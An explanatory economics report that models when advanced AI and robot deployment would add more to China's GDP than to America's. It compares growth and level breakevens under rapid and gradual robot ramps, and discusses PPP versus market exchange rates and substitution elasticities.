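# When AI-driven growth would favour China over the United States: estimating the breakeven date under rapid and gradual robot deployment

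## The question and the economics it rests on

The breakeven date is when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would start to add more to China's economy than to that of the United States. Both economies would probably gain. Which gains more depends on what work AI automates and in what order, because the two countries have different mixes of work and different equipment for automating it.

The United States is ahead in the most capable AI models and in the computing power available to train and run them, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that office and knowledge work makes up 61 percent of American employment and that white-collar pay makes up 74.2 percent of the American wage bill. China's strength is in making things. Industry and construction produced 35.6 percent of its output in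 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Fourth Quarter and Full Year*. Its factories had 2,027,200 robots in operation in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

AI software therefore first affects the work Americans do most, and it runs on chips owned mostly by American firms. Robots extend AI to work that makes up a larger share of China's economy, and Chinese firms already build and install machines on a larger scale. If robots follow software, the advantage may eventually shift from the United States to China, and the estimated date of that shift depends largely on a guess about how far robots lag behind software.

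### Output, inputs and income shares

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a year, and economic growth is its yearly percentage rise. Economists estimate what AI adds by subtracting a no-AI path, an estimate of how the economy would have grown without AI, from GDP with AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) does this for the United States up to 2030. It puts GDP 1.6 percent above the no-AI path in its mildest scenario, 8.3 percent above in the middle one and 32 percent above in the most extreme, and it assigns no probability to any of them. The subtraction matters even more for China, whose economy grew by 5.0 percent in 2025 according to official figures. Without it, an estimate would count growth that China would have had anyway as a gain from AI.

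GDP is produced with labour, the work people do, and capital, the equipment they use, which includes factories, lorries, power stations, AI chips and robots. The capital stock is the amount of this equipment that exists at a given moment. Investment adds to it and wear reduces it. A production function is a formula for calculating output from the quantities of labour and capital. It also includes an efficiency term, total factor productivity, for growth that extra inputs cannot explain. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) attributes most growth in rich countries to total factor productivity, because these countries already have a great deal of capital.

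Income shares show how much of a country's income goes to each input. Korinek and colleagues put American workers' share at 60 percent; on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Korinek used the rounder figures of two-thirds for labour and one-third for capital. In a competitive market an input earns about what it adds to output, so a small percentage increase in any input raises GDP by roughly that percentage times the input's share. If AI adds 10 percent to a country's supply of office work, GDP rises by about 3 percent where office work earns 30 percent of income, and by about 4.5 percent where it earns 45 percent. AI software therefore raises GDP more in the economy where office work earns a larger share, even if both countries use identical AI. A lead in compute makes the addition larger.

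Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) at the International Monetary Fund found this pattern in *The Global Impact of AI*, which simulates the world economy. They combined each country's exposure to AI (how far its jobs overlap with what AI can do) with its readiness to adopt the technology and its access to chips and data. Over a decade, the United States gained the most of any region, 5.6 percent of GDP if AI raises productivity a lot and 1.9 percent if it raises it a little. China's gain was near the middle. It scored well on readiness but lower on exposure, because manufacturing is a larger part of its economy relative to services. These results are decent evidence about AI used on a computer but weak evidence about robots, since welders and bricklayers have low exposure almost by definition on this measure.

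### Cognitive and physical work

Cognitive work is work that a person can do through a computer, and physical work is work that needs a body or a machine to act on the world. Transformative AI is AI that can do enough human work to change the growth rate of a whole economy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, so a country could have AGI but hardly any robots.

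Most jobs mix cognitive and physical work, so any count depends on how jobs are classified. Korinek and colleagues sort by occupation. They count management, professional, sales and office jobs as cognitive, which covers 62.4 percent of American workers. The rest include electricians, builders, cooks and drivers. This method classes surgeons as cognitive workers, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that any such split is a simplification. Murugan and colleagues cover 141 countries but lack sufficiently detailed occupational data for China, so an estimate for China may have to rely on industry figures. Services produced 57.7 percent of Chinese output in 2025, but they include physical work such as delivery and cleaning. Estimates of the cognitive share of work are therefore uncertain for both countries, and more so for China.

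One reason machines might take over the two kinds of work at different times is that movement takes more computation than it seems to. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet needs almost none, while walking on two legs over uneven ground needs a great deal, though people find it effortless. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this observation, now called Moravec's paradox, in 1988.

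An illustration in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that the world's compute grows at about 22 percent a year, so that machines can do all cognitive work after about 11.5 years and all physical work after about 92. The gap is about eighty years because the calculation implies that an hour of physical work requires roughly ten million times as much compute as an hour of cognitive work, and because compute grows slowly. Korinek and Suh report that the compute behind leading AI systems has doubled about every six months. If all compute grew at that pace, the gap would shrink to about twelve years. Neither figure is a forecast, because robots also need motors, hands and factories to make them, but the comparison shows how sensitive the timing is to the growth rate of compute.

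### Why one kind of work holds back the other

Weighting by income share works for small changes but fails for large ones, because different kinds of work depend on each other. For example, a building firm with 40 people in the office and 60 on its sites might finish ten houses a year. If AI takes over all the office work and the 40 office workers leave, the firm still builds ten houses, at lower cost. If they all retrain and move to the sites, it builds between sixteen and seventeen. After that, better software does not increase output, because every house still needs six people on site.

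A rival firm with 20 workers in the office and 80 on site gains less from the same software, which raises its output from ten houses to twelve and a half. Once both firms have made their software gains, either can double its output by doubling its site labour, whatever its original mix, so the firm that can get robots faster pulls ahead. China's case in the later stage therefore rests more on its ability to produce robots than on its present share of physical work. But a larger workforce takes more robots to double. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) gives China's labour force as about 770 million, and the country has about 2.6 factory robots for every thousand workers. The United States, with a labour force of some 170 million, has about 2.3, so China's fivefold lead in robots nearly disappears when measured per worker.

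Actual economies are more flexible than the building firm. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when inputs must combine in fixed proportions and rises as one input can more easily replace another. Below one, the inputs are complements, and plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5 across tasks. At that value, if cognitive work starts at half of all income and the quantity of physical work stays fixed, a tenfold increase in cognitive work raises output by 82 percent, a hundredfold increase raises it by 98 percent, and an unlimited supply would no more than double it. But published estimates range from below one to above one, and above one this ceiling disappears. If the higher estimates are right, an early software lead should remain valuable for much longer.

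Tasks are also complements in Korinek and Suh's model, and machines can do any task below a difficulty threshold that rises over time. They run four scenarios. In business as usual, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, and growth looks much like the past century's. In two others, machines can do everything within twenty years or within five, and output grows up to about ten times as fast. The fourth is closest to software without robots, because AI rapidly automates cognitive jobs but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse at first, as labour becomes abundant relative to the work left for it. Then the capital stock catches up, labour becomes scarce again, and wages rise along with output.

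In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, by 2030 the wage in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent below its no-AI path, and the wage in all other occupations is 34 percent above it because physical work has become relatively scarce. Their model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which they give as the main reason for stopping at 2030.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines which work holds back growth in the very long run. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless that work expands or becomes enormously valuable. His examples include producing energy, housing and feeding people, and logistics. Accessory work, which a later version of the paper calls supplementary work, can stay fixed without stopping growth. Fine dining, crafts and the performing arts are perhaps examples. He argues that AI and people could divide the bottlenecks between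 them for a while, but compute keeps growing and the number of people does not, so the economy would produce ever more of the work done by AI and a fixed amount of the work done by people. To keep growing, it must use AI for all the bottlenecks.

Once that happens, output grows at the same rate as compute. This does not necessarily favour the United States, because Restrepo's compute is a broad category. He defines AGI as able to do all valuable work, including physical work, and where necessary he counts the energy that machines use as part of compute. His theorem describes where an economy ends up, but the breakeven date falls during the transition, when the stock of machines matters a great deal.

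Machines that make machines could lift the physical limit. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start from the case where labour is the scarcer factor and limits output. If capital can fully replace labour, that limit disappears, and growth depends on how many new machines one machine can build in a year and how much of its income the country reinvests. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the constraint after transformative AI arrives is physical capital, meaning compute and robots, and AI's share of output may rise sharply for a time before this constraint limits it. The size of that rise depends on how much of the old machinery, designed for human operators, AI can run. A country with many factories would therefore do better if AI could run them as they stand than if it had to re-equip them first.

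### Where the question came from

Much of the recent debate goes back to 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series Situational Awareness. He argued that the country leading in superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could grow by tens of percent a year, and that within ten years its economy would dwarf those of its rivals. His forecast depended on robotics being solved, after which he expected robot factories to multiply quickly. Elsewhere in the series, he conceded that China is better than the United States at building things. He was referring to the power supply for data centres, but the point applies at least as well to robot factories.

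Later writers examined the economic half of his claim separately. The online essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* examines whether the leader could achieve dominance through growth alone, without military conquest. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), at the research organisation RAND, modelled when an early lead in AGI becomes permanent, which is a different question from the year in which China begins to gain more.

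*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the strongest challenge to the idea that a lead in AI automatically produces wealth. It assumes AGI exists and asks what the United States or China could do with it. It argues that having AGI does not by itself bring dominance. A state has to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and this could sometimes prove unworkable. CNAS lists faster growth and greater productive capacity as one of five ways AGI could shift the balance of power, alongside influence over information, military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and downstream political effects. It also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim there that it is in Silicon Valley. An estimate of the breakeven date therefore needs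 separate dates for having AGI and for gaining from it, and the delay between them may differ in the two countries.

The sharpest disagreement is over how long robots will lag behind software. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder argues that AGI would soon lead to robots, so that physical output could double about once a year. If he is right, the period in which only software counts will be short. Cheap robots need not favour China, either. Cerutti and colleagues cite earlier research in which advances in robotics widen the gap between rich and developing countries, especially when robots replace unskilled workers. China falls between the two groups, and a robot saves an employer more where wages are higher.

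Few published models estimate the breakeven date. Most address related questions, such as each country's GDP after ten years of AI, AI's effect on the United States alone, or the conditions under which a lead lasts. The Council of Economic Advisers collects estimates of AI's effect on GDP that range from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent, but nearly all are for the United States or the world, and it excludes AGI from its analysis. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* compares the two countries directly. In its simulation, the United States leads but China accelerates, and Chinese output may overtake American output under certain conditions, though the simulation does not give a firm year.

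The sources also disagree on whether China would ever gain more than the United States. Cerutti and colleagues forecast that the United States will stay ahead for all ten years they cover, and Aschenbrenner expected the leader in AI to stay in front, while the simulation allows for China to gain more. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) doubt that anyone can name the biggest winner with much confidence, and point out that it may be neither country. Some of the disagreement arises because the sources study different things. A ten-year forecast for office software and a theory of self-multiplying factories can both be right. The rest is a real dispute over how soon machines will take on physical work, and at what cost.

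## Choosing what to measure

The breakeven date depends on what "favours China" means, as well as on how fast AI and robots spread. It could be, for example, the year China's economy overtakes America's in size, or the year AI starts to add more to Chinese growth than to American growth.

### Gaining more and overtaking

A country gains from AI to the extent that its economy rises above its no-AI path. It overtakes another country when its economy becomes larger. In an illustrative case some years after AI's arrival, with GDP in arbitrary units:

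| Country | GDP without AI | GDP with AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 120 | 132 | 12 units (10 percent) |
| China | 90 | 108 | 18 units (20 percent) |

China gains more in both units and percentages, yet its economy is still smaller than America's.

China's economy could also overtake that of the United States without gaining more from AI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects China to grow by 4 percent in 2027 and the United States by 2.3 percent, according to SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026*. If those rates continued and the exchange rate did not change, China's economy would become the larger in about 25 years without any boost from AI. The Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel, in *Europe, the US, and China* (2026), thinks overtaking may take many decades or never happen, because China's population has peaked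 and its productivity growth has slowed.

A forecast of when one country's output will overtake the other's depends heavily on ordinary growth, while a comparison of their gains from AI depends on it much less. If AI multiplies whatever output a country would have had without it, that baseline cancels out of the percentage gain.

### The three breakevens

AI's yearly addition to growth is the difference between a country's growth rate with AI and without it, in percentage points. The accumulated gain is the percentage by which GDP exceeds what it would have been without AI. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that transformative AI arrives at the start of 2030. Software gives the United States a quick gain that fades as physical work holds it back, while China gains slowly at first and then faster as robots spread.

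| Year | Addition to US growth (points) | Addition to Chinese growth (points) | Accumulated US gain (percent) | Accumulated Chinese gain (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2031 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2032 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| 2033 | 4 | 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 2034 | 3 | 4 | 21 | 11 |
| 2035 | 3 | 5 | 24 | 16 |
| 2036 | 2 | 6 | 26 | 22 |
| 2037 | 2 | 7 | 28 | 29 |

The growth breakeven is the year in which AI's yearly addition to growth becomes larger in China, here 2034. The level breakeven is the year in which the accumulated gain becomes larger in China, here 2037. It comes later because China first has to make up an American lead that reaches 11 points in 2033. (The accumulated columns simply add up the yearly points. Compounding them changes the gains slightly but neither date.)

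The arrival breakeven is the earliest arrival date of transformative AI at which China gains more than the United States over a fixed number of years. An analyst can find it by rerunning the example with later arrivals. With a five-year window and arrival in 2030, the United States gains 21 percent and China 11. Robots would probably improve even without transformative AI, so suppose each year of delay lets China start one row further down its column while the American numbers stay the same. China's five-year gain is then 15 percent if AI arrives in 2031, 20 percent in 2032 and 25 percent in 2033, so the arrival breakeven is 2033. With an eight-year window, China is already ahead if AI arrives in 2030. The arrival breakeven therefore depends on the window, and an analyst needs to report both.

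The growth breakeven is the easiest of the three to misjudge from data. The Council of Economic Advisers calculates that AI-related investment raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, not counting any productivity gains from that investment. A pause in building data centres could push AI's contribution to American growth below its contribution to Chinese growth for a year, even if AI's capabilities hadn't changed. A careful definition requires the contribution to stay larger in China for several years.

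Most published forecasts give AI's effect on the level of GDP. Goldman Sachs' 7 percent, one of the estimates the Council collects, is a gain in global GDP after ten years, or about 0.7 points of extra growth a year. Entering it in a model as an annual growth rate overstates the effect tenfold. A level at one date also cannot show when China's yearly gain from AI would overtake that of the United States.

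### Exchange rates and purchasing power

Comparing the two countries' gains in dollars requires converting yuan to dollars, while comparing percentage gains does not. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) cites the IMF's October 2026 forecasts, which put 2026 GDP at $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China at market exchange rates. At those rates, the American economy is about 51 percent larger.

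Purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts for the lower cost of many things in China by valuing a haircut or a washing machine at the same price in both countries. At PPP, China's GDP is $44.6 trillion, about 37 percent more than America's, according to VnEconomy's *20 nền kinh tế lớn nhất thế giới theo hai cách tính*. America's GDP is the same at market exchange rates and at PPP because the dollar is the reference currency.

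The choice of measure moves the level breakeven date by years. The table below shows the percentage gain China needs to match each 1 percent gain in the United States. It keeps the two economies at their 2026 relative sizes and extends the example past 2037 by holding America's addition at 2 points a year and raising China's by one point each year.

| Measure of the gain | Chinese gain that matches a 1 percent US gain | Level breakeven in the example |
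|---|---|---|
| Total GDP in dollars at PPP | 0.73 percent | 2036 |
| Percentage of each country's own GDP | 1 percent | 2037 |
| Total GDP in dollars at market exchange rates | 1.51 percent | 2040 |
| GDP per person in dollars at PPP | about 2.9 percent | after 2045 |

Economists disagree about which conversion suits a comparison of national power. Frankel accepts PPP for living standards but prefers market rates for power. If China and the United States both offer a South Pacific island money for a naval base, the island compares the offers at the current exchange rate, so low domestic prices do not help China's bid. According to Frankel, fellow trade economist Paul Krugman prefers PPP mainly because exchange rates are unstable. Frankel replies that PPP estimates are unstable too. They rest on price surveys conducted only every three to six years, and successive revisions cut China's estimated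 GDP by 40 percent, raised it by 21 percent, cut it by 16 percent and raised it by 5 percent.

Frankel's reply weakens the case for PPP as a smoother measure. But a government that pays its own soldiers and builds ships in its own yards mostly pays domestic prices, so PPP still seems the better guide to what it can make at home. Krugman (2026), in *Geoeconomics, Part I*, argues more generally that the rankings differ because they measure different things, and that the right one depends on how a person thinks power works.

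Forecasts at market rates must also assume a future exchange rate. The October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) holds inflation-adjusted exchange rates at their average for August 2026. By October 19 the yuan had reached about 6.68 to the dollar, its strongest since July 2022, according to The Standard's *Yuan hits 4-year high as strong GDP data tempers need for stimulus* (2026). The IMF estimates that the yuan's real value is 21.3 percent too low, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). If the yuan rose by a fifth against the dollar, China's GDP would be about $26 trillion and the American lead would shrink to 26 percent, even with no change in output.

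### Who gets the gain

Measuring output per person changes the comparison again. In 2017 the two economies were almost the same size at PPP, $19.6 trillion for China and $19.5 trillion for the United States, but China's income per person was lower than that of Brazil, Iran, Thailand and Mexico, according to Project Syndicate's *Who Has the World’s Largest Economy?*. China has about four times as many people as the United States. As long as AI does not change a country's population, its percentage gain is the same in total as per person. But to match America's gain in dollars per person, China needs nearly three times America's percentage gain, even at PPP.

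GDP counts production within a country's borders, regardless of who owns the equipment. National income counts what the country's residents earn, including profits from abroad, and leaves out profits that go to foreigners. Suppose robots in China add 10 units to Chinese output, of which 4 go to Chinese workers and suppliers and 6 to the robots' owners. If Americans own half the robots, they receive 3 units, so China's GDP rises by 10 but its national income by only 7. American national income rises by 3, while American GDP does not change. In this case, the breakeven date is later for national income than for GDP. Ownership matters more if machines take over more work and workers' share of income falls.

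China could also gain from the assets it owns abroad. Its current-account surplus, the excess of its earnings from the rest of the world over its payments, was 3.7 percent of GDP in 2025 and should reach 4 percent in 2026, according to the IMF figures in ABC Color's *El FMI rebaja una décima, hasta el 4,5 %, su previsión* (2026). A country with a surplus acquires more assets abroad than foreigners acquire in it. Ten years of 4 percent surpluses would give China additional net foreign assets worth about 40 percent of a year's GDP. These would add 2 percent to Chinese income at a 5 percent return, and 6 percent at a 15 percent return. If AI makes capital more profitable everywhere, China could therefore share in an American boom through its savings.

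### Industrial output

GDP counts a legal opinion and a lorry equally if they sell for the same price, whereas industrial output includes only the lorry and can grow at a very different rate. In the first nine months of 2026, China's economy grew by 4.6 percent while output in its high-tech industries grew by 14.3 percent, according to Мінфін's *Світова економіка перевищить $128 трлн* (2026).

Industrial output would probably give an earlier breakeven date than GDP. AI that writes contracts and software adds little directly to the number of lorries a country builds, so the early US lead would be much smaller on this measure. The United States would still keep any gains from better factory design and planning.

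*Economic Size and Economic Power* (Krugman, 2026), a lecture on how countries use trade as a weapon, gives a reason to consider industrial output separately. When trade stops, the importer usually loses more than the exporter, because workers who made goods for export can often make something else, while a country that depends on an import may have no good substitute. Frankel's example is China's control of rare earth exports. A country that gains a lot of GDP from AI services could therefore still be vulnerable if it has to import the machines it needs.

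### AI services that cost almost nothing

GDP values things at their prices, so it can understate the benefit of a service whose price falls towards zero. Suppose households spend 2 percent of their income on tutoring. AI gradually cuts the price to a hundredth of its original level and families use ten times as much, so spending drops to 0.2 percent of income. If statisticians track the price correctly, the extra tutoring adds about 1.8 percent to GDP. A second hundredfold price cut with another tenfold rise in use adds only about 0.18 percent, because tutoring is by then a much smaller share of total spending.

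That shrinking weight is not necessarily an error, since people value their hundredth lesson less than their first. Errors arise when statisticians miss the price cut and read the drop in spending as a drop in output. They then subtract 1.8 percent from GDP instead of adding it, a mistake of 3.6 percentage points from one small service. That is large compared with the 5.6 percent gain that Cerutti and colleagues simulated for America over a decade. Free services hardly count in GDP, apart from any advertising they carry. AI that a firm uses in its own work is less of a problem, because its effects appear in the output the firm sells.

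Something similar has already happened in computing. In a discussion of AGI with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. But he points out that the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, now costs more to rent than it did three years ago. AI services may stay expensive for as long as demand for compute keeps growing as fast as supply, in which case GDP would capture more of their value.

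New products make growth even harder to measure. On a podcast by the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell argues that no single number can capture growth when new kinds of goods keep appearing. He imagines an economy whose only product is horses. Any standard index of output doubles when the number of horses doubles, so with enough horses it exceeds any figure for a modern economy. But a middle-class American today would not swap places with the owner of a million horses. If AI brings medicines or services that do not exist today, the estimated gain depends partly on how statisticians link the old goods to the new ones.

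These errors probably make the measured breakeven too early. The undercount is largest for cognitive services, which produce most of the American gain in the early years, whereas robot-made goods are easier to count. Chinese households would use cheap AI services too, so part of the undercount cancels out when the two countries are compared.

### Which measure to use

The best default measure of which country AI favours is each country's percentage gain in GDP over its no-AI path. It needs no exchange rate, and it makes gains from software and gains from robots directly comparable.

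An analyst comparing living standards should use national income per person at PPP, and should list free AI services separately because income figures largely leave them out. GDP per person is an acceptable substitute only if foreigners own few of the robots.

Total GDP is the right measure for shares of world output, but which country is ahead depends on whether GDP is converted at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP). At market rates, the United States produces about 25 percent of world output in 2026 and China about 17 percent. At PPP, using the world total from the April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), China produces about 20 percent and the United States about 15 percent. Frankel's argument supports using market rates to compare what each country can buy or offer abroad, but a forecast should also give the PPP result.

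Total industrial output is a better measure of production capacity in a conflict than GDP, and output per person hardly matters. Physical quantities such as tonnes of steel or numbers of ships and drones are better still where they exist, because they don't require an exchange rate or a price index. But they leave out the quality of the software and chips inside the weapons, which an analyst has to judge separately.

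## Building a two-country model

Estimating the breakeven date requires a model that turns assumptions about AI, robots and each country's mix of work into yearly additions to growth. The simplest such model uses the same formula for output in both countries, with separate numbers for each.

### The formula for output

The model has three inputs. Cognitive work (C) and physical work (P) are the amounts of each that get done, whether by people or by machines. Capital (K) is the other equipment that firms use, such as buildings, vehicles and ordinary machinery. Output (Y) is the three multiplied together, each raised to the power of its income share:

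Y = A × Kᵃ × Cᶜ × Pᵖ

In this Cobb-Douglas function, A is total factor productivity and the shares a, c and p add up to one, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. Doubling only one input raises output by less. With a cognitive share of 0.45, for example, doubling cognitive work raises output by 37 percent.

AI and robots enter the formula as extra work. AI that reviews contracts adds to C, and a robot that lays bricks adds to P. Capital covers only the remaining equipment, so AI hardware and robots are not counted twice.

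The cognitive share is the part of income that pays for cognitive tasks, whether people or machines do them. Wages are a good guide to it while people do nearly all those tasks, but a worse one later, because the pay for an automated task goes to the machine's owner. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, American workers' share of income falls from 60 percent to 45 percent by 2030. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* uses the same kind of formula with only cognitive and physical work. In that model, workers' share of income drops to about half once machines do all the cognitive work, and to zero once they do the physical work too.

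### From output to growth

When a formula multiplies its inputs, its growth rate is a sum. If growth compounds continuously, then:

growth of Y = growth of A + a × growth of K + c × growth of C + p × growth of P

Subtracting the no-AI path removes everything that AI does not change. The baseline model keeps total factor productivity and capital on their no-AI paths, which leaves two terms:

AI's yearly addition to growth = c × extra growth of C + p × extra growth of P

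Keeping productivity on its no-AI path assumes that AI does not speed up research. Korinek and colleagues allow for faster research, but it raises labour productivity by well under one percent by 2030 in all three of their scenarios because physical tasks still limit research. They think this estimate is probably too low because their model omits some of the ways research could speed up automation. Leaving out faster research looks tolerable over the few years of a rapid path, but less so over twenty years.

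Holding capital fixed leaves out much more. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises American productivity by 2.9 percent but GDP by 8.3 percent, and nearly all the difference comes from the extra capital that AI attracts. The baseline therefore understates the gain in both countries, possibly by different amounts, so the model needs a separate assumption about how capital responds.

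### When China gains more

Writing the two-term formula once for each country and comparing the results gives the condition for China to gain more in a particular year:

(p × extra growth of P in China) − (p × extra growth of P in the US) > (c × extra growth of C in the US) − (c × extra growth of C in China)

The left side is China's advantage in physical work and the right side is the US advantage in cognitive work, both in percentage points of GDP growth. Each advantage combines a share with a growth rate, so a country can have an advantage through a large share, fast growth or both. Without robots, the left side is zero, so China cannot gain more than the United States as long as the United States has any advantage in cognitive work.

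An example with invented numbers shows how the condition works:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Cognitive share | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Physical share | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Extra growth of cognitive work from AI | 10 percent a year | 8 percent a year |
| Extra growth of physical work from robots | r a year | 2r a year |

AI software adds 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 points a year to American growth and 0.25 × 8 = 2 points to Chinese growth, a difference of 2.5 points in favour of the United States. Robots add 0.15r in the United States and 0.30 × 2r = 0.60r in China, a difference of 0.45r in China's favour. The two differences are equal when 0.45r = 2.5, so r is about 5.6 percent. At that pace, AI and robots together add about 5.3 points a year to growth in each country.

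The rate r measures growth in all physical work, including work done by people, not growth in the number of robots. If robots supplied 2 percent of a country's physical work, raising the total by 5.6 percent in one year would require nearly four times as many robots. The assumption that robots add twice as much in China is also uncertain, because China's fivefold lead in factory robots, reported by CSIS, is a lead in the number already installed, which does not by itself show how fast that number will grow.

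Robots will not start at 5.6 percent a year. The example assumes that r is zero when transformative AI arrives and then rises by a fixed amount, k, every year. This is the robot ramp. On the rapid path k is 0.02, so r is 2 percent after one year and 4 percent after two. On the gradual path k is 0.005, and r takes four years to reach 2 percent. The evidence for the two speeds is a separate matter, but their effect on growth is easy to calculate:

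| Years after AI arrives | US, rapid path | China, rapid path | US, gradual path | China, gradual path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 6.9 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 8.1 | 16.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

The figures are percentage points added to yearly GDP growth. The growth breakeven comes when r reaches 5.6 percent, which takes 2.8 years on the rapid path and 11.1 years on the gradual one. The gradual path takes about four times as long because k differs fourfold between the two.

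A straight-line ramp is a reasonable approximation for the years around the breakeven but a poor one long afterwards, so the bottom rows of the rapid columns should not be taken literally. They imply that after twelve years robots would be expanding China's physical work by 48 percent a year.

### Why the level breakeven takes twice as long

The level breakeven comes after 5.6 years on the rapid path and 22.2 years on the gradual one, exactly twice as long as the growth breakeven in each case.

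This is because the gap between the two countries' additions changes at a constant rate. It starts at 2.5 points in America's favour and, on the rapid path, shrinks by 0.9 points a year, reaching zero after 2.8 years. It then widens in China's favour at the same rate, reaching 2.5 points after another 2.8 years. China's gains on the United States in the second period therefore exactly offset its losses in the first.

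If the American edge starts at e and shrinks by m each year, the accumulated American lead after t years is et − ½mt². The lead returns to zero at the level breakeven, t = 2e/m, which takes twice as long to reach as the growth breakeven, t = e/m. This ratio holds for any shares or growth rates, provided the cognitive edge stays constant and the ramp stays linear. The level breakeven takes more than twice as long if the growth of robot work levels off, because China's yearly advantage stops widening, and less than twice as long if that growth accelerates.

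The accumulated American lead peaks at the growth breakeven, at 3.5 points on the rapid path and 13.9 on the gradual one. At the gradual path's level breakeven, both economies are 3.3 times as large as they would have been without AI. That is a large gain from software and robots with capital held back, and it comes from assuming that cognitive work grows by 8 or 10 percent a year for more than two decades.

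### When software cannot stand in for physical work

A Cobb-Douglas function has an elasticity of substitution of one, so enough extra cognitive work can always make up for missing physical work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an example from scientific research, with a share of 0.7 for cognitive work and 0.3 for physical inputs. If laboratories and equipment do not grow at all, speeding up research growth tenfold takes 3.7 times as much cognitive work as it would if physical inputs did not matter.

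If the two kinds of work are poor substitutes, it cannot. The model can allow for this by first combining them into total work, W, with an elasticity of 0.5, and then multiplying W by capital as before:

W = 1 ÷ (s/C + (1 − s)/P)

Y = A × Kᵃ × W¹⁻ᵃ

Here s is the cognitive part of the income that goes to work, 0.75 in the United States (0.45 out of 0.60) and about 0.45 in China (0.25 out of 0.55). C and P both start at one. As cognitive work becomes unlimited, s/C shrinks to nothing, and W can rise no further than P/(1 − s). With no robots, P stays at one, so W rises at most fourfold in the United States and 1.8-fold in China. Raising these figures to the powers 0.60 and 0.55 gives the cap on output. Unlimited cognitive work multiplies American output by at most about 2.3 and Chinese output by about 1.4. (If capital grew in step with output, the caps would be the full 4 and 1.8.)

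The American cap is higher because physical work, which stays scarce, makes up less of the American economy. Without robots, the United States would keep the larger gain permanently and there would be no breakeven. But the yearly boost to American growth would shrink towards zero as the gain neared the cap, so even modest growth in China's physical work could then exceed it.

A lower elasticity therefore brings the breakeven forward, especially when robots are slow:

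| Elasticity between the two kinds of work | Growth breakeven, rapid path | Level breakeven, rapid path | Growth breakeven, gradual path | Level breakeven, gradual path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 2.8 years | 5.6 years | 11.1 years | 22.2 years |
| 0.5 | 2.6 years | 5.5 years | 8.8 years | 19.7 years |

On the rapid path, cognitive work has little time to outgrow physical work, so the elasticity hardly matters. On the gradual path, American cognitive work has grown 2.4-fold by the growth breakeven, and American physical work by only a fifth. The share of US income from work that goes to cognitive tasks has by then fallen from 75 percent to about 60 percent, and each further increase in software adds less to output.

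### How poor are the substitutes?

Economists who model AI choose different elasticities. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares the tasks that machines cannot yet do to weak links in a chain. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he calculates in one case that if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs, GDP would rise by only 19 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives his elasticity as 0.2, which reproduces the 19 percent figure. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the world economy, has a default equivalent to about 0.61.

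The general rule is that the cap on W equals 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity. Applying it to the example's shares gives the most that cognitive work alone could add to each country's output:

| Elasticity | Used by | Largest US gain | Largest Chinese gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Jones | 23 percent | 9 percent |
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti | 43 percent | 15 percent |
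| 0.5 | Korinek and colleagues | 130 percent | 40 percent |
| 0.61 | Epoch AI | 260 percent | 67 percent |
| 1 or more | | no limit | no limit |

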